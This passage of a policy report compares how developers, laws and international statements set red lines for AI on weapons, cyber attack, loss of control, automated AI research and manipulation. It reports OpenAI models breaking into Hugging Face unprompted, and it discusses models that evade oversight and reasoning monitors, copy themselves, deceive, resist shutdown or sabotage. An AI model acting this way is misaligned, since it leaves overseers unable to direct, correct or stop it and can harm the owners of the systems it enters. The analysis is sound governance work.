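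A model that could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but not a biological or chemical one, could reach Google DeepMind's threshold but would not reach any weapons threshold in OpenAI's or Anthropic's main policy. OpenAI and Anthropic do cover nuclear threats in the documents they wrote for legal compliance. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*, published in December 2025 to meet SB 53, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyber offence. OpenAI warns that its main policy and its compliance document may define catastrophic risk differently.

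### The baseline

To say that a model "helps", a developer needs a baseline, the situation without the model against which it measures the extra help. The texts that give one use different baselines:

- OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry: unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
- Anthropic's threshold for new weapons: a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- Google DeepMind's threshold: no generative AI.
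- SB 53: information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind.

Suppose a new model gives a novice useful advice that chatbots already gave in 2023. OpenAI counts this as help because its baseline is 2021, when there were no such chatbots. Google DeepMind also counts it if the advice adds enough harm. Under a 2023 baseline like Anthropic's, the advice adds no help.

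OpenAI compares the help a model provides with what was available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a present-day world without generative AI. These baselines give different results once something other than AI improves. For example, if a better search engine had appeared in 2024 and a model only matched it, the model would still count as providing help under OpenAI's baseline but not under Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's baseline therefore becomes stricter over time, and perhaps too strict, since it could eventually count help that anyone can get elsewhere.

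Fixed baselines, however, make gradual increases in danger easier to notice. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, every increase can look small while the total danger keeps growing. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by not counting AI models as sources of public information, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answer.

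Developers can reintroduce the moving baseline at a later stage. Anthropic allows "marginal risk" analysis when deciding whether to go ahead, so it can argue that its systems add relatively little to the risk other AI systems already pose. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI also considers marginal risk. A model might therefore cross a threshold measured against a 2021 or 2023 baseline and still be released because competitors have similar models.

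### OpenAI's two cyber levels and Google DeepMind's one

Baselines disappear almost entirely from the lines on cyber attack. OpenAI has two levels, and a model can reach each of them by either of two routes. It reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, and OpenAI gives two forms this can take:

- automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets
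- automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in real operations.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its ability to exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. A model can also reach Critical if, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out new attack strategies against well-defended targets. Observers of July's break-in at Hugging Face disagreed over the phrase "of all severity levels", which applies only to the criterion on unknown flaws. A model could reach Critical through new attack strategies regardless of how severe the flaws it used were.

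OpenAI's general definitions explain the gap between the levels. High means that a model significantly increases existing kinds of danger, while Critical means a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, called High vague and Critical extremely high. The second criticism soon became outdated, because OpenAI placed Astra at Critical less than seventeen months after publishing the 2025 version.

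Google DeepMind has one level. In the September 2025 version, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a model reaches it by giving enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Anterola and colleagues call this threshold outcome-based and OpenAI's levels capability-based. They think OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, but they found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A model that barely reached Google DeepMind's level would therefore belong in the same category as one as capable as Astra.

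### One model, two answers

The same model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Here is a made-up example.

Suppose a model can find and exploit flaws in a common type of office software without human help. Attackers use such flaws in real operations, so the model reaches High. But criminals already have cheap conventional tools that work on the same software, and most victims recover from an attack within a day. The model adds a few successful attacks a year, each with modest losses. This harm would not occur in a world without generative AI, but it is not severe, so the model stays below Google DeepMind's level.

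A year later the software's maker blocks the conventional tools, and hospitals start to rely on the same software. The model still works and its abilities haven't changed, but the harm it adds has grown and may now reach Google DeepMind's level. To apply an outcome-based threshold properly, a developer has to keep track of changes in the world as well as in its model.

Google DeepMind defines its levels by the risk a model may pose "absent mitigation measures", so restricting who used the model could not have kept it below the level. The difference between the two companies in this example comes from the baseline and the size of the harm.

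Each company's threshold covers cases that the other's may miss, so OpenAI's High is not simply the stricter one. The objection in the forum post was that models might make human attackers far more effective before they automate anything. Such a model could add enormous harm and reach Google DeepMind's level while a person still directed every attack. Whether it reached High would depend on how OpenAI interpreted its wording, which refers to removing obstacles "including by" automation. The word "including" allows for other ways, but both of OpenAI's examples involve automation.

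### Anthropic's missing cyber category

Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2, from May 2025, included a category for models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, but Anthropic wrote that the exact threshold and the safeguards it would require were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without defining the threshold or the safeguards. Anterola and colleagues write that testing continues, but with no policy commitment to trigger safeguards. The current version has not restored the category.

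In April 2026, two months after dropping the category, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws across major operating systems by itself. According to CSIS, this greatly increased the Trump administration's concern about frontier AI safety.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) says that safeguards on the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and that security professionals can apply for three tiers of wider access. In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed legal duties for frontier developers on four categories of risk, including offensive cyber operations.

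Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but the company has one in its compliance framework, which describes a system of tiers for cyber offence. SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A published threshold matters even when safeguards already exist, because a company can relax a safeguard much more easily when no published line requires it. Anthropic's main policy would oblige it to report noteworthy changes to safeguards described in its regular risk reports, but not to keep those safeguards.

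### Attacks by people and attacks by AI

The texts differ most over whether they cover attacks directed by a person. SB 53 covers a cyber attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. On a plain reading, a gang that directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital falls outside this part of the definition, regardless of how many patients die. The IDAIS line has the same limit, because it concerns systems able to attack "autonomously".

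The EU Code covers models that enable large-scale sophisticated attacks, either by making such attacks easier for malicious people or by increasing the damage they can do. The hospital gang's case could fall under it. China's framework also covers both kinds of attack, since its listed risks include automated attacks and human attacks that AI makes more efficient.

Meta's framework includes cyber attack outcomes for automated break-ins at well-protected companies, automated discovery of serious unknown flaws, and fraud and scams that cause widespread economic damage. Most other texts would not treat fraud as a cyber attack, so the category covers different crimes in different texts.

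### States' own weapons and hackers

Governments' red lines mostly do not bind their own weapons and cyber programmes. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to both civilians and an army must still assess the model's CBRN and cyber risks, but the Act does not apply to a system that an army builds solely to attack foreign networks.

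SB 53 has an exemption with a similar effect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". When a federal agency lawfully uses a model in a cyber operation, the developer does not have to treat the resulting danger as a catastrophic risk. China's framework is guidance, and its passage on weapons covers terrorists and extremists, not the state's own forces.

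An AI rule with a military exemption leaves states freest in their nuclear and cyber programmes. States that have joined the biological and chemical weapons conventions are barred from making those weapons, with or without AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, recognises five nuclear powers, and no treaty bans states from offensive cyber operations altogether.

The IDAIS statement has no exemption. Taken literally, its red line on weapons would stop a nuclear power from using any AI system that substantially improved its ability to design warheads. Few of the governments that would have to adopt such a line are likely to accept that reading.

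American policy in 2026 has concentrated on who else gets the capability. On 12 June the federal government used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for people who were not US citizens, according to CSIS. A voluntary scheme the same month lets companies give the government access to models before release. Neither measure, as CSIS describes it, limits what the government's own agencies may do with the models. (By October, Anthropic listed a newer version of Fable among its generally available models.)

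### Where the wording agrees

The first table compares the lines on weapons and the second those on cyber attack.

| Text on weapons | Who is helped | Which harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors of any skill | CBRN attacks or accidents | None given |
| California's SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act is close to it) | Anyone who gets expert-level help | CBRN weapons, with mass casualties or very large damage | Public information from sources other than AI models |
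| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Extremists and terrorists | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | None given |
| IDAIS statement | Any actor, including states | Weapons of mass destruction | None given |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Highly dangerous new threats; for a model working alone, some known ones too | None given |
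| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential | None given |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-resourced teams | Chemical or biological weapons on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | CBRN threats with severe additional harm | No generative AI |
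| Meta | Small low-skill groups up to well-funded experts | Chemical and biological weapons | What people could do without the model |
| xAI | Anyone who makes a restricted request | CBRN weapons | None; xAI counts answers |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Depends on the scenario | Biological and chemical threats | No fixed year |

| Text on cyber attack | Who is helped | Which harm | Baseline |
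|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors of any skill | Large-scale sophisticated attacks | None given |
| California's SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act is close to it) | Nobody; the model acts without meaningful supervision | Attacks with mass casualties or very large damage | None specific to cyber |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Attackers in general | Automated or more efficient attacks | None given |
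| IDAIS statement | Nobody; the system attacks autonomously | Serious financial losses or equivalent harm | None given |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated use of significant flaws | None given |
| OpenAI, Critical | Anyone, or nobody if the model acts alone | Unknown flaws across many critical systems, or new attack strategies | None given |
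| Anthropic's main policy | No threshold since version 3.0 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Anyone | High-impact attacks with severe additional harm | No generative AI |
| Meta | Anyone | Break-ins at well-protected companies, unknown flaws, mass fraud | What people could do without the model |
| xAI | Anyone who makes a restricted request | Cyber weapons | None; xAI counts answers |
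| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Depends on the scenario | Cyber offence | No fixed year |

The red lines largely agree on biological weapons. Almost every line in the first table would cover a model that gave a terrorist with a science degree and little money decisive help in making a known pathogen that could kill thousands. The main exception is xAI's, because its test depends on how often the deployed model answers. The texts differ when the person is a specialist, the weapon is nuclear, or the model only repeats what older models already offered.

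The texts agree much less about cyber attack. Most would cover a model that, without supervision, broke into well-defended critical infrastructure and caused enormous damage. For less extreme cases, they share little more than the category name. The EU's and Google DeepMind's texts may cover a person who uses AI to attack more effectively, but California's definition and the red line scientists set in Beijing do not. That is a large omission, since a model can make human attackers much more dangerous well before it can replace them.

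## Loss of human control and automated AI research

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. The break-in therefore also concerns the red lines on loss of control, which is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. These red lines have to describe what the system itself does, or the skills that would let it do so, whereas red lines on weapons mostly describe a person whom a model might help.

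Several issuers also have red lines on automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human labour. This is not harmful in itself, and developers want it badly. But Anterola and colleagues warn that AI capabilities might then improve faster than defences against misuse. New models might also become harder to understand, which would make it easier to lose control of them. They think it is not yet feasible to model the specific paths to harm, as they do for cyber attacks, because there is no precedent.

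### Copying, power, deception and shutdown

The Beijing scientists' red lines (IDAIS) require both human approval and human assistance for a system to copy or improve itself. A system that copies itself with an engineer's approval but without human assistance therefore still crosses the line. The line on deception covers only deception about the other four lines, so a system that lies about whether it has finished a task does not cross it.

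None of the five lines mentions shutdown. A system that disabled its own off switch would cross one of them only if doing so counted as an undue increase in its power. The Global Call's examples do cover this case, because they include a ban on developing any system that people cannot immediately shut down once they have lost control of it.

The EU Code of Practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication, deception, power seeking and resistance to changes in goals as possible sources of this danger. Developers that sign the Code must assess these risks and may go ahead only if they judge them acceptable, so the Code does not automatically forbid a model that can copy itself.

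California's SB 53 counts a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk if this could contribute to mass casualties or very large damage. Developers must also report to the state if a model deceives them to get around their monitoring, provided this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The law does not require them to withdraw the model.

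China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists similar behaviours as future dangers, including AI systems acquiring outside resources by themselves, copying themselves and competing with people for control. The framework is guidance, so it recommends precautions but does not require them.

Official Chinese warnings about AI grew stronger in November 2026, when *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned of frontier models that already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a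 post on the forum LessWrong. The essay is not a regulation and gives Chinese developers no new duties.

### How developers handle the same behaviours

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for autonomous replication or the undermining of safeguards. It treats both as research categories, which means OpenAI studies them but has not set a level at which it must act. OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control are in the Frontier Governance Framework.

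Google DeepMind has two levels for a model's ability to undermine human control. A model reaches the lower level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the higher level if the company cannot rule this out even when monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

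Anthropic also considers how much opportunity a model has for sabotage. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that are capable of some subterfuge, because sabotage by such a system could make a later catastrophe more likely. A model could therefore count as more dangerous under this policy if staff gave it more access, even if it gained no new skills.

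xAI relies on a test score. Under its August 2025 framework, it may deploy a model that lies in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. A model that lied 40% of the time would pass. This might well be compatible with the IDAIS line, since the test is not about whether a model misleads people over its dangerous abilities, but it is a lax standard for a developer that needs to trust what its model reports.

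The table separates texts that forbid the behaviour from those that only require someone to look for it.

| Text | Does it forbid the behaviour? | Does it require testing or assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | Yes: unapproved or unassisted copying, undue power seeking, consistent deception about the red lines | Yes; developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines |
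| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes; the developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, with reports of serious incidents |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Recommended |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Research only, with no threshold |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | Yes, at two levels of ability to undermine control |
| Anthropic's main policy | No | Yes, for the risk of sabotage |
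| xAI's framework | Only a rate of lying of half or more on one test | Yes |

Suppose a research model copies itself to a rented server without being asked, and engineers delete the copy an hour later. The IDAIS proposal is the only text in the table that forbids this, and it is not binding. Under the EU Code, the developer would probably have to report a serious incident and reassess the risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for copying, so the copying alone would not require OpenAI to stop anything.

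### The developers' tests for automated research

Developers have more precise red lines on automated research than on loss of control, and most of the automated research lines are based on speed. OpenAI's Critical level is for a model that can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI gives an early and a late sign of one. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign, which Anterola and colleagues quote, is a model "causing a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would be completed in four weeks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises the same halt as for cyber attack.

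Anthropic's earlier test measured progress in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If an algorithm becomes three times as efficient, the same computers provide three times as much effective compute. A model crossed the threshold if it could cause two years of progress in one year, at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress meant growth of 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

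Anthropic has since replaced this test. In version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, the threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at double the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI.
- It is plausible that much of this doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from other causes such as more staff or more computers.

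In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Anthropic has since issued versions 3.3 and 3.4.

Google DeepMind's test has no numerical threshold. A model reaches the first level if developers have used it to accelerate AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company links this level to stronger security against model theft. A model reaches a further level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost as the team.

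These tests give a warning at different times. Anthropic's can apply as soon as the company expects the pace of progress to double. Google DeepMind's wording, "has been used", and OpenAI's late sign both require the acceleration to have happened already. At five times the normal pace, waiting three months for confirmation would allow 15 months' worth of progress.

### One year of progress, several verdicts

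Anterola and colleagues show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests can be equivalent if "several months" means three. Three months at five times the normal pace produce 15 months of progress, and the other nine months at the normal pace produce nine. The year's total is 24 months of progress, double the normal amount.

But progress in a year can also double in other ways. The table applies the tests to four hypothetical years. It assumes that effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, as in Anthropic's example, so *m* months of normal progress multiply it by 9^(*m*/12). It also assumes that AI causes the speed-up, except in the last row.

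| Pace during the year | Progress in 12 months | Growth in effective compute | Anthropic's earlier test | Anthropic's version 3.2 | OpenAI's late sign of Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal for nine months, then five times normal for three | 24 months | 81-fold | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Twice normal all year | 24 months | 81-fold | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Four times normal all year | 48 months | 6,561-fold | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
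| Twice normal all year, because the company bought more computers | 24 months | 81-fold | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The third row is the most worrying because AI would have made four years of progress in one year without producing OpenAI's late sign, which requires five times the normal pace. OpenAI could still place the model at Critical if it judged that the model outperformed human research scientists, but outsiders would find that judgement of skill much harder to check than a release date.

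Google DeepMind could give either answer in any of the first three rows, depending on what it means by "substantially". It also doesn't say which years count as "historical". Anterola and colleagues point out that if the comparison period keeps moving forward, a steady acceleration might never look like a break from the trend.

Anthropic's recent rate of improvement already falls between two of the thresholds. Anterola and colleagues calculated how fast the company's best model improved between the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and the arrival of Mythos in April 2026. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the rate was about 2.7 times Anthropic's earlier trend. This is more than double, but well short of the fivefold increase that they propose as a common floor, based on OpenAI's figure. Whether Mythos met Anthropic's own test depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI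 doing the research, which the index cannot measure.

The IDAIS line on self-improvement is based on human involvement, while a developer's threshold may be based on pace, so each can miss the other's central case. If a company let AI systems improve themselves slowly, with human approval but no human help, it would cross the IDAIS line but might never cross a pace-based threshold. If ten researchers directed thousands of AI agents and made five years of progress in one, they could cross the pace-based threshold but not the IDAIS line, because people approved the work and assisted with it.

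### What AI researchers think of red lines on their own work

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about such limits for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), after inviting 182 people. Seven participants worked at frontier developers, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

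The participants were split over whether red lines were a good idea, but Field and colleagues found that views on the danger itself divided more clearly by employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research and said their leaders encouraged discussion of it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, and one said that people who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said they had watched progress from close up, while sceptics replied that companies have a reason to impress investors.

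However, several of the objections to red lines that Field and colleagues quote came from current or former employees of frontier companies. One of them thought any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might pass it without much happening, and the ban would then have blocked useful progress.

Participants described difficulties with specification, verification and timing. Precise limits such as benchmark scores lose their connection to the danger itself, and the meaning of "self-improvement" is unclear because ordinary software tools already optimise the code that AI systems run on. A researcher at a frontier company expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. A line drawn too early could hold back beneficial work, while one drawn too late would be useless.

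The tests above support the worry about specification. OpenAI's "fifth of the time" is easy to check, but a year of progress at four times the normal pace would fall short of it. Google DeepMind's "substantially" could cover that year, though it is harder to check.

Almost all participants supported transparency measures, and five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. They suggested requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, and giving outsiders more visibility into models used only internally. Such visibility matters because a red line that applied only at release would miss models that do AI research inside a company and are never released. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release.

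The sample was small and not random, and one author developed the categories alone. Some of the evidence may have dated quickly. For example, a professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, but about a year later Qiushi published its warning about one.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI has proposed limits based on how capable models are. In an earlier blog post quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, the company opposed deploying superintelligent systems "without robust methods to align and control them", but did not rule out building them.

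Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further on 30 November 2026. In the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

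OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

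Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that AI's abilities come mostly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that developers' other techniques mainly make use of the result. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

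Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going beyond it. One possible requirement is a replacement for monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, a method he expects to become less reliable. The agreement would be an industry-wide conditional commitment. But as Constantin noted, OpenAI's post of 30 November does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

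### Objections to perplexity

Scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 91. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182, the first scores 0.70 and the second scores 0.50, which makes the second look far more advanced. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for, and it probably is, for instance by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.

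A harder problem is that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, including with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) observed that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to models that reason step by step. He still thought perplexity was useful as one measure among several.

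This gap affects OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, happened within those three years. Developers who tracked only perplexity might have missed almost all of the kind of progress that OpenAI uses to define the threshold.

The flat period also distorts measurements of speed. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss, or log-perplexity, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The earlier pace was low partly because progress was coming from other kinds of training, so AI as a whole may not be improving seven times as fast, even though the figure is higher than the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's Critical test.

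Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which nobody would be measuring.

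Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily game the perplexity measure by worsening a model's score while hardly reducing the abilities the developer cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that a developer could deliberately sabotage the score, but thought most other plausible measures were even easier to game.

Stein-Perlman also objected that companies could stop at any limit on finished models but continue their research. They would then accumulate better algorithms, and could advance suddenly once the limit moved or someone stole the work. Such a limit would therefore leave companies free to continue automated research. Stein-Perlman preferred to cap computing power or, failing that, to delay the use of new models.

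### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a delay of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under the legislation he outlined, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

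OpenAI's example provides a way to estimate how much the wait would slow progress. If four weeks is a fifth of the normal time for a generation, the normal time is 20 weeks, or 140 days. If each generation needs the previous one's help from the start, a 60-day wait would limit progress to about 2.3 times the 2024 pace (140 ÷ 60), and a 90-day wait would limit it to about 1.6 times (140 ÷ 90). Either wait would rule out the fivefold pace in OpenAI's test, but only the 90-day wait would also rule out the doubling in Anthropic's.

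The real effect could be weaker, because a developer could use older models to work on the next generation during the wait, or release many small improvements, none of which counted as "much stronger". But a waiting period is easier to check than the pace tests. An inspector with access to a company's records could check whether it had waited 60 days, and would not first need to determine what caused the last acceleration.

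### Whether governments have a counterpart

Governments have no real equivalent of the developers' thresholds for automated research. The EU comes closest. A recital to the AI Act mentions the danger of models copying themselves or training other models, and the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risk. But neither text sets a pace of progress or a degree of automation at which a developer must stop. Developers could set such a limit themselves in the risk tiers they write for the Code.

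Automated AI research would happen inside companies, and SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law concerns the harm that might result, so a company could automate all of its research without breaching SB 53, provided it followed its own published framework. China's framework warns about models copying themselves but also sets no threshold for automated research.

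*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the voluntary accord six AI companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Altman, quoted by thezvi, has suggested that talks on perplexity could build on the companies' promise in the accord to develop common standards. For now, if a developer's AI systems began to produce a new generation of models every four weeks, only rules the developer had written itself would require it to stop for that reason.

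## Manipulation, surveillance and military use

Legislators and diplomats set red lines on manipulation, surveillance and weapons before developers did, drawing on human rights law, consumer protection and arms control, whereas developers wrote most of the red lines on automated research. The lists differ more here than on biological weapons, and they contradict each other on political speech. Developers' safety frameworks hardly mention these harms, but their usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, cover many of them. The gap therefore looks smaller when the comparison includes usage policies.

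### The practices banned in the EU

EU legislators banned eight practices in Article 5 of the AI Act and added two more in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. They adopted it on 8 July, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The new bans have applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The table gives the closest counterpart to each ban. Its last column covers OpenAI's public usage policies, as revised in October 2025.

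| Banned by Article 5 | United States | China | OpenAI's usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Texas bans systems intended to incite self-harm, violence or crime | Rules against algorithms that induce addiction or overspending | Banned |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Partial, such as California's duties for companion chatbots | Partial, mainly for minors | Banned |
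| Social scoring | Texas bans it for government bodies | No general ban | Banned |
| Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | No general ban | No general ban | Banned |
| Mass scraping of faces for recognition databases | Partial, such as consent rules in Illinois | Consent rules in data protection law | Banned without consent |
| Reading emotions at work or school | No general ban | No general ban | Banned |
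| Inferring race, beliefs or sexuality from biometric data | No general ban | No general ban | Banned |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Bans in some cities | Allowed for public security | Banned |
| Sexual deepfakes without consent (new) | Publishing them is a federal crime | Illegal as obscene content | Banned |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material (new) | Largely criminal | Illegal as obscene content | Banned |

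OpenAI's column is full, probably because the company drew on the EU's AI Act when it wrote its terms. Some of its wording follows the Act closely, including the exception that lets employers and schools read emotions for medical or safety reasons, and a company that sells in Europe has an obvious reason to copy European law into its terms. OpenAI's terms are stricter than the Act in places, since Article 5 lets police use live facial recognition to look for missing people, terrorists and suspects in serious crimes.

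Texas has the closest American counterpart to the EU's bans, in force since January 2026, but the state has to show that someone intended the harm. Its ban on social scoring applies only to government, while the EU's also covers companies. In China, the government is the main user of public facial recognition. China joined other UNESCO members in adopting the recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not binding.

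The two new bans are not absolute. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called the measure "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The ban covers systems sold for that purpose, but according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), it covers other systems only if the seller has not taken reasonable safety measures. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists measures for developers to consider, including filtering training data, training models to refuse, and checking prompts and outputs.

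A general-purpose image model may therefore remain legal even if someone tricks it into producing child sexual abuse material. The prohibition is absolute for the person who makes the material, but it works like a conditional commitment for the model's developer.

### Political speech in China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article forbids obscene content and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, which most other countries also restrict.

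A Chinese national standard makes these rules testable. Providers assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. xAI sets almost the same limit, one answer per 20 restricted requests, but its restricted requests concern things like chemical weapons, while the Chinese questions include political ones. The standard also requires the model to refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions, some of them about China's political system, so a developer can't comply by making its model avoid politics altogether.

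The US Constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protect much of the speech that these rules forbid. Anthropic's usage policy also bars customers from using Claude, its AI model, to censor content for a government. Chinese law requires providers to filter political criticism, so they cannot comply with it without doing what Anthropic forbids. A developer could satisfy every list's rules on weapons by following the strictest, but that is not possible for censorship.

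The US government has a much weaker rule on content. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but developers can still offer other models to the public.

### Large-scale manipulation

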